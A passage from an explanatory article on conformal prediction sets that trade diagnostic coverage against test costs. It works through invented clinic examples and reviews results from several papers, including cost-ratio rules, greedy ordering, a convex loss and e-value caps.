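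As a result, no value of $\lambda$ brings the mean cost below 3.5. If $\lambda$ is below 0.0125, the lists are the same as with the single probability cut-off. If it is higher, the heavier penalty on cost puts anxiety on the lists for type B patients before embolism is added for type A patients. Coverage is then only 82.5%, so embolism has to be added too, which raises the mean cost to 4.0.

The right $\lambda$ also depends on the unit of cost. If a clinic switches from dollars to cents, every cost becomes 100 times as large, so $\lambda$ must be divided by 100 to give the same lists.

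### Choosing lambda and recomputing the cut-off

Since nobody knows the best $\lambda$ in advance, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tried five values, from 0.001 to 10. They divided the patients not used for training into validation, test and calibration sets.

1. On the validation patients, compute a cut-off for each value of $\lambda$.
2. On the test patients, build the lists with each of those cut-offs and record their average cost. Choose the $\lambda$ with the lowest average.
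3. On the calibration patients, compute a new cut-off for the chosen $\lambda$, and use only this cut-off for future patients.

The experiments used half of the cases for calibration, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing. With the same split, a hospital with 4,000 past patients would use 2,000 for calibration, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

The tuning works well only if the test group is large. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost under the chosen $\lambda$ is within

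$$2B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the best one on offer, where $m$ is the number of values tried, $n$ the number of patients, and $B$ the most that any list can cost. With five values, a maximum cost of 10 units and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is about 1.0 unit for 1,000 patients and 3.3 units for 100. A margin of 3.3 would be useless in the two-type clinic, where the lists cost 3.5 on average.

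The third step protects the coverage guarantee, which depends on exchangeability. If the designer had also used the calibration patients to choose $\lambda$, the selected value might suit those patients unusually well. Their scores would then tend to be lower than a new patient's, and so the cut-off would tend to be too low. Using a fresh group of patients once $\lambda$ is fixed makes the counting argument valid again. Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation* that this works however many settings the designer tried beforehand, because only one of them is used on the calibration patients.

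Wu and colleagues also tested keeping the cut-off from tuning instead of recomputing it. On a set of hard-to-classify photographs with a target of 80%, coverage over 50 random splits averaged 79.1% with the old cut-off and 80.1% with the recomputed one. Recomputing also enlarged the sets, from 23.8 labels to 25.3. On a small medical dataset, where the task was to predict a number for each diabetes patient, coverage averaged 80.5% either way. Skipping the recomputation may therefore do no visible harm, but coverage is then no longer guaranteed.

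Researchers disagree about whether tuning always requires separate data. Zeng and colleagues compared tuning on the calibration data with tuning on separate data, and found that the coverage loss depended mainly on how many numbers were tuned. For a method with one adjustable number, the loss was 0.04 percentage points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It was 6.6 points for a method with two numbers per class, and 21.3 points when they retrained the model's last layer. They conclude that simple tuning doesn't need separate data.

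The penalized score has only one number to tune, $\lambda$, so reusing the calibration patients to choose it would probably reduce coverage very little. But Zeng and colleagues prove only that, with five values of $\lambda$ to choose from, the loss is at most 4.9 percentage points with 1,000 patients and 15 points with 100. They acknowledge that this bound is loose.

Using separate groups for tuning and calibration is also difficult when a disease is rare, because it leaves fewer patients for calibration. Suppose a hospital has records of 40 aortic dissections and wants to calibrate that disease on its own. With all 40 it can set a coverage target of 97.5%, which requires at least 39 patients. If half of them go to tuning, the highest target it can set is about 95%. A hospital in that position might reasonably tune a single $\lambda$ on the calibration patients and accept an approximate guarantee,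 but it should not tune a separate weight for each disease that way.

A riskier shortcut is to build two 90% lists for each patient, one with each of two scores, and show the doctor the cheaper one. Each list omits the true diagnosis for up to 10% of patients, so if the wrong list is always the cheaper one, the doctor sees a wrong list for up to 20%. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) gives a correction that restores the 90% target, provided the rule for choosing a list does not depend on the calibration data. Picking the shorter list usually violates this condition, because the length of each list depends on a cut-off calculated from those data.

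### Deriving the cost-ratio rule

The cost-ratio rule keeps a diagnosis when its probability divided by its test cost is high enough. It can therefore leave out a diagnosis with an expensive test and keep a less probable one with a cheaper test. The rule has no $\lambda$ to tune, and if the probabilities are exact, no other rule reaches the same overall coverage at a lower average cost.

To see why, treat each combination of a patient type and a diagnosis as an item for sale. Suppose type $x$ makes up a share $p(x)$ of all patients, and a share $p(y\mid x)$ of them have diagnosis $y$. Listing $y$ for that type buys $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ of coverage and adds $p(x)\,\ell(y)$ to the average cost. The coverage bought per unit of cost is

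$$\frac{p(x)\,p(y\mid x)}{p(x)\,\ell(y)}=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\ell(y)}.$$

How common the patient type is cancels out of the ratio. The designer should add the items with the highest ratios first and stop when coverage reaches the target.

The formal result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 to find the most powerful statistical tests. Researchers have since recast conformal prediction and several of its extensions in the language of hypothesis tests (*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, 2026). Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, state the lemma in the form needed for prediction sets. Let each item have coverage $f$ and cost $g$, both zero or greater. If some cut-off $t$ gives the items with $f/g\ge t$ a total coverage of exactly $1-\alpha$, then those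 items are the cheapest collection with total coverage of at least $1-\alpha$.

The proof takes only a few lines. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) writes the condition as $f\ge t\,g$, which avoids dividing by zero. Let $C^*$ be the collection of all items that satisfy it, and let $C$ be any other collection with at least as much coverage. Since $C^*$ contains exactly the items for which $f-t\,g$ is zero or greater, no collection has a higher total of $f-t\,g$:

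$$\int_{C^*}(f-t\,g)\;\ge\;\int_{C}(f-t\,g).$$

Rearranging gives

$$t\left(\int_C g-\int_{C^*} g\right)\;\ge\;\int_C f-\int_{C^*} f\;\ge\;0.$$

The last step holds because $C$ covers at least as many patients as $C^*$. So if $t$ is positive, $C$ costs at least as much as $C^*$.

Sadinle and colleagues applied the lemma to lists in which every entry costs the same. The average cost is then proportional to the average length, and the best rule is a single probability cut-off. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues extended the result to arbitrary additive costs.

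### The rule in the two-type clinic

Dividing each probability by its test cost changes the order in which diagnoses come in.

| Item | Probability ÷ cost | Coverage once it is included |
|---|---|---|
| Strain, type B | 0.80 | 40% |
| Reflux, type A | 0.70 | 75% |
| Anxiety, type B | 0.15 | 82.5% |
| Anxiety, type A | 0.10 | 87.5% |
| Embolism, type A | 0.04 | 97.5% |
| Embolism, type B | 0.01 | 100% |

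Adding the fourth item raises coverage above 85%, so the cut-off is 0.10. The prediction set is {reflux, anxiety} for type A patients and {strain, anxiety} for type B patients.

| Rule | Type A list | Type B list | Coverage | Mean cost | Embolism coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single probability cut-off | Reflux, embolism | Strain | 85% | 3.5 | 80% |
| Penalized score, best $\lambda$ | Reflux, embolism | Strain | 85% | 3.5 | 80% |
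| Cost-ratio rule | Reflux, anxiety | Strain, anxiety | 87.5% | 2.0 | 0% |

The cost-ratio rule has higher overall coverage than the single cut-off and costs 43% less, but it never lists embolism for anyone.

Coverage jumps from 82.5% to 87.5% because the model cannot distinguish between type A patients, so no cut-off gives exactly 85%. Sadinle and colleagues point out that a randomized rule, as in the original lemma, solves this problem. Here the system would list anxiety for a random half of type A patients, which gives coverage of exactly 85% at a mean cost of 1.75. Few clinics would want to choose a patient's tests at random. Without randomization, the lowest possible mean cost is 2.0. Lists that omit embolism reach the target only if they include all four of the other items, and listing embolism for even one patient type adds 2.5 to the mean cost.

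### Calibrating the ratio

Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023) note in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* that with the true probabilities, one could optimize any objective and find each set's coverage by adding up the probabilities in it. A real model only estimates these probabilities, so the cut-off has to come from calibration patients. Calibration restores the overall coverage guarantee, but the sets may no longer have the lowest total test cost.

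Unlike a high nonconformity score, a high ratio is a reason to keep a diagnosis, so the cut-off should be a low value. The designer computes the ratio for each calibration patient's true diagnosis and uses the $\alpha$ quantile of these ratios as the cut-off. With 99 calibration patients and an $\alpha$ of 0.15, this is the 15th smallest ratio, because (99 + 1) × 0.15 = 15. By the same counting argument as before, the list omits a new patient's true diagnosis with probability 15%.

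Cortes-Gomez and colleagues use the $\alpha$ quantile when they derive the rule for known probabilities, but they write $1-\alpha$ for the calibrated version. In the two-type clinic, the 85% quantile of the ratios is 0.80. With that cut-off, only strain would stay on the list, type A patients would get an empty list, and coverage would be 40%. They report coverage close to the target in their experiments, so the mistake is probably in the text and not in the code. A designer can avoid the problem by dividing cost by probability instead. This ratio is an ordinary nonconformity score, so the usual upper cut-off is correct.

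Noarov and colleagues propose a method that needs no score. Their algorithm adjusts the model's probabilities as cases come in, so that they are right on average across the cases where a given rule lists a diagnosis. Adding up the probabilities of the listed diagnoses then gives a reliable estimate of coverage over many patients. The same probabilities can serve several rules at once, so two clinics with different cost tables could share one model. The method needs the true diagnoses as it runs, and in medicine these can take weeks to arrive.

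### Relative costs and free tests

The cost-ratio rule depends only on the relative costs of the tests. Doubling every cost halves every ratio and the cut-off, so the lists stay the same. Unlike the penalized score, the rule gives the same lists whether costs are measured in dollars or cents.

Adding the same charge to every test's cost can change which diagnoses stay on the list, because it changes the ratios between the costs. Suppose one test costs $100 and another costs $500. If the clinic includes a $100 consultation in both, the costs become $200 and $600, and the second test is three times the price of the first instead of five times.

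A diagnosis with a free test always stays on the list, because when $\ell(y)=0$ the condition $p(y\mid x)\ge t\,\ell(y)$ holds for every patient, however improbable the diagnosis. In the first chest-pain example, muscular pain had a probability of 3% and led to no test, so the rule would list it for everyone. Listing it adds no test costs, but many such diagnoses would make the list slow to read.

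Free entries can also push diagnoses with expensive tests off the list. Each free entry adds some coverage, so the other diagnoses have less to contribute and the system can reach its target with a higher cut-off. Giving every entry a small minimum cost, such as the cost of the doctor's time, would prevent the worst cases. The minimum shouldn't be too small, because a diagnosis whose test costs 0.01 has 100 times the probability-to-cost ratio of an equally probable one whose test costs 1.

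### Why embolism disappears

Anxiety and embolism each affect 12.5% of patients in the two-type clinic, but the cost-ratio rule covers every patient with anxiety and none with embolism because of the price of the embolism test. If that test cost less than 2 units, embolism would stay on the type A list and its coverage would be 80%. Above 2 units, anxiety in type A patients has the higher ratio, and embolism coverage falls to zero. A small change in the cost of one test can therefore remove a disease from every list while overall coverage stays above its target.

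Leaving embolism off the list is the correct solution to the problem as stated, because overall coverage counts a missed embolism the same as a missed case of anxiety, and the cost table includes only the cost of testing, not the harm of leaving an embolism untreated. Keeping embolism on the list requires an extra constraint, such as a minimum coverage for that disease.

The rule penalizes diseases with expensive tests, and these are not always the dangerous diseases. The chest-pain patient in the first example had a probability of 0.25 for reflux and 0.17 for embolism. If an endoscopy costs $1,500 and a lung scan $500, the ratios of probability to cost per $1,000 are 0.17 for reflux and 0.34 for embolism, so embolism moves ahead. Dissection also requires a $500 scan, but its ratio is only 0.08, mainly because its probability is just 0.04.

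Rare diseases can lose coverage even when all tests cost the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that minimizing set size under only an overall coverage target can have poor results. Sadinle and colleagues illustrate the problem with two classes, one of which makes up 95% of cases. The classes overlap on a single measurement, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −1 for the common class and 1 for the rare one. With these numbers, the smallest sets that reach 95% overall coverage include the true class for only about 24% of rare cases, and the smallest that reach 90% include it for about 9%. If the rare class also has the more expensive test, the cost-ratio rule lowers its coverage further.

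### Results on five image datasets

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tested both methods on image classification, with a coverage target of 90%. Three of their datasets contain everyday objects or living organisms. The other two are versions of Fitzpatrick, a collection of clinical photographs of skin conditions. One of these is a cleaned version that leaves out conditions the model rarely recognized.

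Each label received a random penalty of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 instead of a clinical cost, and the cost of a set was the sum of its labels' penalties. The savings below are relative to standard conformal sets. For every dataset, the paper's table of $\lambda$ values includes one with a lower cost than the $\lambda$ used in its main comparison, so a separate column covers the lowest-cost $\lambda$.

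| Dataset | Labels | Model accuracy | Saving, penalized score as reported | Saving, penalized score with cheapest $\lambda$ | Saving, cost-ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 71% | 76% | 81% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 72% | 83% | 95% | 96% |
| iNaturalist | 51 | 90% | 88% | 94% | 94% |
| Fitzpatrick | 114 | 37% | 16% | 17% | 30% |
| Fitzpatrick, cleaned | 49 | 54% | 35% | 40% | 49% |

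The cost-ratio rule produced the lowest-cost sets on all five datasets, although on iNaturalist its lead over the best $\lambda$ was too small to be meaningful. The paper's text, however, says that a well-tuned penalty tends to do best on the three larger datasets. That matches its results for non-additive costs but not for additive ones.

Percentages are safer to use than the raw costs. The standard sets for CIFAR-100 contain 14.6 labels on average and cost 29.1, or about 2 per label, which is impossible if no penalty is above 1. The other datasets have a similar mismatch. If the only cause is that the researchers used a different scale for the penalties, the percentages are unaffected.

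The largest savings are probably due in large part to a weak baseline. On iNaturalist, the model's top guess was right 90% of the time, so a list with that single label would have roughly met the target, but the standard sets averaged 17.1 labels out of 51. Almost any method that shortens such lists will cut their cost, even if it ignores cost differences between labels. Sadinle and colleagues' single probability cut-off would be a better comparison, because it gives the shortest lists without using costs. The paper does not report it for additive costs, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from the cost information.

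The skin photographs are the closest to a diagnostic task, but they showed the smallest savings. The model recognized only 37% of conditions correctly on the full Fitzpatrick dataset, and standard sets needed 41.8 conditions on average to reach 90% coverage. Few doctors could use a list that long, even if it cost 30% less. In another experiment, on the cleaned version of the dataset, the researchers stopped the model's training at several levels of accuracy. Costs fell as accuracy rose, and their methods beat the standard sets at every level.

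Random penalties also hide the problem with embolism. A random draw can give melanoma a penalty of 0.25 and a harmless mole a penalty of 1, so dangerous conditions get no higher penalties on average than harmless ones. In a hospital, dangerous diseases are often more expensive to test for, because confirming one may take a scan or a catheter. Hospital costs also vary more than the penalties in these experiments, where the largest was four times the smallest. The label with the largest penalty therefore needed at most four times the probability to stay in the set. If one test costs $10 and another $1,000, the diagnosis with the expensive test needs 100 times the probability.

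Cortes-Gomez and colleagues checked for uneven coverage by comparing sets of different sizes. For the penalized score on the cleaned skin dataset, coverage was between 87% and 91% in every size group. They did not publish this breakdown for the cost-ratio rule with additive costs, but it would not have revealed a missing disease anyway. In the two-type clinic, every list under that rule has two entries, so the breakdown would show only the overall coverage of 87.5%.

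## Building the set when tests are shared or the budget is fixed

Diagnoses often share a test. With suitable timing of the contrast dye, a single chest CT scan can show both a clot in the lung arteries (pulmonary embolism) and a tear in the aorta (aortic dissection). If the scan costs 5 units, a list containing both diagnoses costs 5 to test, but adding the test cost for each diagnosis gives 10. The table below applies the cost-ratio rule (probability divided by test cost) to an invented patient with four candidate diagnoses.

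| Candidate diagnosis | Probability | Test | Cost | Probability ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism | 0.50 | Chest CT | 5 | 0.100 |
| Reflux | 0.25 | Endoscopy | 4 | 0.063 |
| Pericarditis | 0.15 | Echocardiogram | 3 | 0.050 |
| Dissection | 0.10 | Chest CT | 5 | 0.020 |

Dissection has the lowest ratio, so the rule drops it first. That saves nothing, because the patient is having the scan for embolism anyway.

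### A cost with diminishing additions

The obvious repair is to charge for each test once. If $c_t$ is the price of test $t$, the cost of a list $S$ becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(S)=\sum_{t} c_t\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{some diagnosis in } S \text{ needs test } t\}.$$

All four diagnoses together now cost 12 units instead of 17. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues use a cost of the same form, but with disease categories in place of tests, each costing 1.

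Costs like this have diminishing additions, which mathematicians call submodularity. If list $A$ is part of a longer list $B$, then adding a diagnosis $y$ to $B$ costs no more than adding it to $A$:

$$\mathcal{L}(B\cup\{y\})-\mathcal{L}(B)\;\le\;\mathcal{L}(A\cup\{y\})-\mathcal{L}(A).$$

Adding dissection to an empty list costs 5 units. Adding it to a list that already includes embolism costs nothing.

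The property can fail when doctors have a choice of tests. Suppose there are three diseases and three scans that cost 1 unit each, and each scan checks a different pair of the diseases. Adding the third disease to a list with only the first is free, because one scan checks both. But adding it to a list that already has the first and second costs 1 unit, because no single scan checks all three. A designer can avoid this by deciding in advance which test or tests each diagnosis needs.

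### Two ways to order the diagnoses

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues give two methods for cases where the cost of a set isn't the sum of the costs of its diagnoses. The simpler one extends their penalized score. It ranks the diagnoses from most to least probable and counts only the cost each one adds to those above it. The score is again the running probability plus $\lambda$ times the running cost. With $\lambda=0.01$, dissection scores 1.00 + 0.12 = 1.12, compared with 1.17 if the method had counted the scan twice.

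That helps a little, but dissection still enters the set only after reflux and pericarditis, which are more probable and require 7 units of extra tests.

The other method changes the order. It builds the list one diagnosis at a time, and at each step adds the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{M-\mathcal{L}(S\cup\{y\})}{1-\hat p(y\mid x)},$$

where $S$ is the list so far, $\hat p(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability for diagnosis $y$, and $M$ is an upper limit on what any list can cost. A probable diagnosis makes the denominator small, and a cheap one keeps the numerator large. Algorithms that take the best next step without looking further ahead are called greedy.

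For this patient, $M$ can be 12, the cost of the full list. Embolism comes first. Dissection comes second because its value at that step is (12 − 5)/0.90, or 7.8, compared with 4.7 for pericarditis and 4.0 for reflux.

| Position | Ranked by probability | Running probability | Running cost | Greedy order | Running probability | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Embolism | 0.50 | 5 | Embolism | 0.50 | 5 |
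| 2 | Reflux | 0.75 | 9 | Dissection | 0.60 | 5 |
| 3 | Pericarditis | 0.90 | 12 | Pericarditis | 0.75 | 8 |
| 4 | Dissection | 1.00 | 12 | Reflux | 1.00 | 12 |

The nonconformity score of a diagnosis is its cumulative probability in the greedy order, and split conformal prediction uses the calibration patients' scores to set the cut-off. The coverage guarantee holds because the system orders every calibration patient's diagnoses by the same procedure. However, the greedy order moves some improbable diagnoses forward, so the true diagnosis tends to come later and have a higher score. This raises the cut-off and can make the lists longer.

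The paper's printed formula has an extra condition that cannot be right. It allows a new diagnosis only if the probabilities on the list, including the new one, add up to at most $\alpha$. With an $\alpha$ of 0.10, embolism could never be on this patient's list. The algorithm is supposed to solve an optimization problem, stated just before it, that requires a total of at least $1-\alpha$. A limit of $\alpha$ would make sense for the diagnoses left off the list, so the condition may come from a procedure for removing diagnoses rather than adding them. Changing the limit to $1-\alpha$ wouldn't fix the formula, because calibration needs a score for every diagnosis, including those past the limit. The workable reading is to ignore the condition, order all the diagnoses, and let the calibrated cut-off determine where the list ends.

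The choice of $M$ affects the greedy order, although the paper presents the method as free of tuning. With any $M$ above 29, reflux comes second for this patient, and the method loses the advantage of the shared scan at that step. As $M$ grows, the greedy order approaches the ranking by probability. The cost of the full list is a natural choice because it is the smallest $M$ that is always high enough.

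### Skin photographs grouped by type of disease

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues also tested these methods on the Fitzpatrick photographs of 114 skin conditions, where even good models are right on the first guess only about 30% of the time. Here they penalized each list by the number of disease categories it spanned in an expert-made hierarchy of skin diseases, and did not include the price of any test.

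Their main example is a photograph of a squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The standard method returned nine conditions, some benign, some malignant and some not growths. The greedy method returned five, all from one malignant category. The text calls this category malignant epidermal disease, which fits a squamous cell carcinoma, but the figure's caption calls it malignant melanoma. A doctor with the shorter list would at least know that the patient needs a cancer work-up.

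The averages are less tidy.

| Dataset | Categories, standard | Categories, penalized | Categories, greedy | List length, standard | List length, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick | 6.1 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| Fitzpatrick, cleaned | 4.6 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 17.0 | 29.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 14.6 | 22.2 |
| ImageNet | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 74.8 | 152 |
| iNaturalist | 6.1 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

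On the full skin dataset, the greedy method halved the number of categories but made the lists 50% longer, at 64 of 114 conditions, so the five-item list in the illustration is far from typical. On the three larger datasets, the penalized score did much better than the greedy method. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues suggest that the skin dataset was too small to choose a good $\lambda$. On ImageNet, the lists built with the penalized score averaged 0.96 categories before rounding, which is possible only if some lists were empty.

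Short greedy lists were also less reliable than the 90% target implies. The next table gives the number of lists of each length on the full skin dataset and how often they included the true condition.

| Conditions on the list | Standard lists | Coverage | Greedy lists | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 95% | 24 | 79% |
| 2 to 4 | 42 | 90% | 41 | 71% |
| 5 to 9 | 54 | 89% | 57 | 82% |
| 10 to 49 | 538 | 89% | 131 | 85% |
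| 50 to 99 | 459 | 92% | 711 | 94% |
| 100 or more | 5 | 100% | 103 | 97% |

Greedy lists with fewer than ten conditions included the true one 78% of the time, against 90% for standard lists of that length. With only 122 such greedy lists, the figure could easily be off by 7 points in either direction, but even 7 points higher it would be below the target. The guarantee concerns only overall coverage, so it still holds because the long lists offset this shortfall, but doctors are most likely to act on the short lists.

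It's also unclear how closely the disease categories correspond to tests. One skin biopsy can check for both melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, even if they belong to different categories. To reduce test costs, a clinic would need to replace the categories with the tests it orders and their prices.

### Treating a shared test as one item

The greedy lists are long partly because of how the cost is defined. Once a list includes one entry from a category, adding the rest of that category doesn't increase the cost, so leaving any of it out saves nothing. A small penalty for each entry would discourage these additions.

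The same observation leads to a simpler method when each diagnosis has exactly one test. Leaving dissection off the list saves nothing if embolism is on it, because the chest CT checks for both. A cheapest list can therefore include every diagnosis that a chosen test checks, and the designer can treat each test as a single item whose probability is the total for its diagnoses. The chest CT has a probability of 0.60 and a cost of 5, so its ratio is 0.12. Endoscopy has a ratio of 0.063 and the echocardiogram 0.05. Because the costs of the tests add up, the cost-ratio rule applies to them, and with exact probabilities it gives the lowest average cost for the coverage it achieves.

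For this patient, the rule first lists embolism and dissection, then reflux, then pericarditis. The first three have a total probability of 0.85 and cost 9 units. The greedy order adds reflux last, so it reaches 0.85 only with all four diagnoses, at a cost of 12. To calibrate the rule, the designer divides each test's price by the total probability of its diagnoses and uses the result as the nonconformity score for each of those diagnoses. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues didn't include this rule in their comparison, although it would suit a hierarchy where each condition belongs to one category.

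The method doesn't work if tests overlap in a more complicated way. For example, if embolism needs a blood test and a CT scan, and dissection needs the CT scan and an echocardiogram, no single item corresponds to either diagnosis.

### Bach's loss function

*A Convex Loss Function for Set Prediction with Optimal Trade-offs* (Bach, 2025) presents a more general approach, which works for any cost where each added diagnosis adds less as the list grows. The methods so far start with a model that estimates probabilities and build lists from its output. Bach instead trains a model to produce good lists directly.

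The goal is also more ambitious than overall coverage. Ideally, each patient would get the cheapest list that omits the true diagnosis with a probability of at most $\alpha$, given that patient's own record. But nobody knows the true probabilities for a given record, and even with them, finding the cheapest list is computationally hard. This is true even when costs are additive, because the problem is then a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the best items that fit within a weight limit. The number of possible lists grows from 16 with four diagnoses to about $2\times10^{34}$ with 114.

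Bach makes the problem manageable by putting a price on misses. If $\kappa$ is the price of a miss in units of test cost, the best list minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(S)+\kappa\,P(\text{true diagnosis not in }S\mid x).$$

A computer can solve this efficiently when each added diagnosis adds less testing cost as the list grows. For the example patient, the best list is empty when a miss costs less than 8.3 units. It contains embolism and dissection when a miss costs between 8.3 and 16 units, adds reflux between 16 and 20, and includes all four diagnoses above 20. The two diagnoses that share a scan enter the list together, as they do under the one-item-per-test rule.

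So an 85% target for this patient requires a penalty of at least 16 for a miss. Another patient with the same target might need a penalty of 3 or 50. Bach shows that a single penalty for everybody gives only overall coverage, so the penalty has to vary from patient to patient.

To avoid training a separate model for every price, Bach trains one function, $g(x,y)$, which takes values of zero or less. The list for price $\kappa$ contains every diagnosis with $g(x,y)\ge-\kappa$. Averaging the costs and misses over all possible prices gives a convex loss, which means that training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best as far as $g$ itself is concerned. For additive costs and a patient with true diagnosis $y$, the loss is

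$$\sum_{z}\ell(z)\,g(x,z)+\tfrac12\,g(x,y)^2,$$

where the sum runs over all candidate diagnoses $z$. If a fraction $p(z\mid x)$ of patients with record $x$ have diagnosis $z$, the average loss is lowest when $g(x,z)=-\ell(z)/p(z\mid x)$. A diagnosis is then on the list when its cost divided by its probability is at most $\kappa$. This is the cost-ratio rule again, and the model has learned the ratio without first estimating the probability. For shared tests, the first term charges each diagnosis only for what it adds to the cost, after sorting the diagnoses by $g$.

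For some target probabilities, no miss price leads to the cheapest list that meets the target. For the example patient and a target of 0.75, that list is embolism, dissection and pericarditis, at 8 units. Bach's solution is to randomize between two lists. Choosing the list of embolism and dissection with probability 0.4, and the list that adds reflux with probability 0.6, gives an average probability of 0.75 at an average cost of 7.4 units. As with the earlier randomized rules, few clinics would want to do this.

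Bach tested the method only on synthetic data, where it improved on methods that aim for overall coverage. In theory, it reaches the coverage target for each type of patient, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. With limited data, a final conformal step guarantees only overall coverage. The method is a promising way to handle shared tests, but these experiments don't show whether it works on hospital records.

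### Capping the list and reporting the coverage

Each of these methods starts with a coverage target and accepts whatever testing the lists require. A clinic with one scanner may have to start with a limit on testing instead. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Backward Conformal Prediction*, fix the maximum length of each list and then work out the miss rate they can guarantee.

Their method replaces ranks with e-values. An e-value is a quantity that is never negative and has an average of at most 1. Given $n$ calibration patients with scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the e-value of a candidate with score $s$ is

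$$E=\frac{s}{\frac{1}{n+1}\left(s_1+\dots+s_n+s\right)},$$

which is the candidate's score divided by the average of all $n+1$ scores. A value of 3 means that the candidate fits the patient three times as badly as the average true diagnosis. If the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration patients, the e-value of the true diagnosis averages exactly 1.

Markov's inequality then limits how often the true diagnosis can have a large e-value. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can be 10 or more in at most a tenth of cases, because otherwise its average would exceed 1. In general, the true diagnosis has an e-value of $1/\alpha$ or more with probability at most $\alpha$, so a set that lists every candidate with an e-value below $1/\alpha$ has coverage of at least $1-\alpha$.

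The system caps the list by picking the smallest $\alpha$ that leaves no more than the permitted number of candidates. Suppose 99 calibration scores add up to 30, and a new patient's four candidates score 0.10, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. The e-value of the third is 0.90 ÷ (30.90/100), or 2.913.

| Score | E-value | $\alpha$ at which it leaves the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.332 | Never |
| 0.40 | 1.316 | 0.760 |
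| 0.90 | 2.913 | 0.343 |
| 0.95 | 3.069 | 0.326 |

With a cap of two diagnoses, the system has to remove the candidates with scores of 0.90 and 0.95, so $\alpha$ is 0.343. The doctor gets the first two candidates, with a nominal coverage of 65.7%. Allowing a third diagnosis would raise the coverage only to 67.4%.

These figures are pessimistic because Markov's inequality uses only the average score, so the bound must hold for the worst possible distribution of scores. If the 90th smallest of the same 99 scores were 0.85, ordinary split conformal prediction with a 90% target would return the same two candidates. With scores that can't exceed 1, such as 1 minus the probability, the e-value method can't come close to 90% here. The highest possible e-value is 1 ÷ (31/100), or 3.2, so any list that leaves out a diagnosis has an $\alpha$ of at least 0.31. Gauthier and colleagues used the negative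 logarithm of the probability in their experiments, which gives improbable diagnoses much higher scores and can lead to a lower $\alpha$.

### What an average alpha guarantees

Gauthier and colleagues' guarantee is an average over patients, so the 0.343 isn't a limit on this patient's risk of a miss. Under a fixed cap, $\alpha$ differs from patient to patient, and the overall miss rate is approximately at most the average $\alpha$. The exact result is that the miss rate at a given $\alpha$, divided by that $\alpha$, averages at most 1.

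The approximation is good when $\alpha$ varies little. When $\alpha$ varies a lot, the overall miss rate can be well above the average $\alpha$ even though the exact result holds. Suppose half of the patients have an $\alpha$ of 0.10 and half have 0.50, which averages 0.30. If the system never misses in the first group and always misses in the second, the two ratios are 0 and 2. They average 1, as the exact result requires, but the overall miss rate is 50%. Gauthier and colleagues also prove a bound without the approximation, which is based on the average of $\alpha^2$ and is generally looser.

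A clinic can estimate the average $\alpha$ from its calibration patients by treating each in turn as the new patient, computing $\alpha$ using the others, and averaging the results. Gauthier and colleagues tested this on photographs from ten classes, with 100, 1,000 or 5,000 calibration cases and caps of one, two or three. The estimate was close to the true average, and became more accurate with more cases. Actual coverage was higher than 1 minus the average $\alpha$ in every setting, so the approximation caused no visible shortfall in coverage.

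If the cap is the same for all patients, Gauthier and colleagues point out an easier method. The clinic can list the two most probable diagnoses for each calibration patient and count how often the true one is among them. If that happens for 940 out of 1,000 independently drawn patients, coverage is about 94%, give or take 1.5 percentage points. This method avoids the overly cautious bound that Markov's inequality gives, and most clinics with a fixed cap should probably use it.

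E-values are more useful when the cap depends on the data. In another experiment, Gauthier and colleagues allowed up to three labels for an image if the most similar calibration images had varied labels, and fewer if those labels were mostly the same. A hospital could allow longer lists of diagnoses for unusual patients. The theory permits any data-dependent choice of $\alpha$, so a designer could cap the cost of the tests instead of the number of diagnoses.

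A cap on set size can hide useful information about the model's uncertainty. Gauthier and colleagues apply theirs to a dataset of 569 breast masses, each benign or malignant. With a 98% target, standard conformal prediction gave both answers for 33 of 200 patients, an empty set for one, and a single answer for the rest. Gauthier and colleagues call the 34 empty and two-item sets uninformative, and a cap of one rules out the two-item sets. But a doctor who sees "benign or malignant" learns that the model can't settle the question and that the patient may need a further biopsy. Under a cap of one, the doctor misses that warning unless they also see a high $\alpha$ and know what it means.

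### Limiting the cost of false candidates

A budget can also count only the tests for diseases the patient turns out not to have. *Fast Online Value-Maximizing Prediction Sets with Conformal Cost Control* (Lin, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called FavMac for patients who may have several diseases at once. The designer chooses a value for each disease on the list that the patient has and a cost for each one the patient doesn't have. FavMac then tries to maximize the value while limiting the cost.

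The method has three steps.

1. Estimate the value and cost of adding each disease. If a false candidate costs 1 unit, a disease with probability $p$ and value $v$ has an expected value of $pv$ and an expected cost of $1-p$.
2. Add the diseases in order of expected value divided by expected cost, which gives a sequence of longer and longer lists.
3. Choose the list with the highest expected value among those whose estimated cost is below a calibrated limit.

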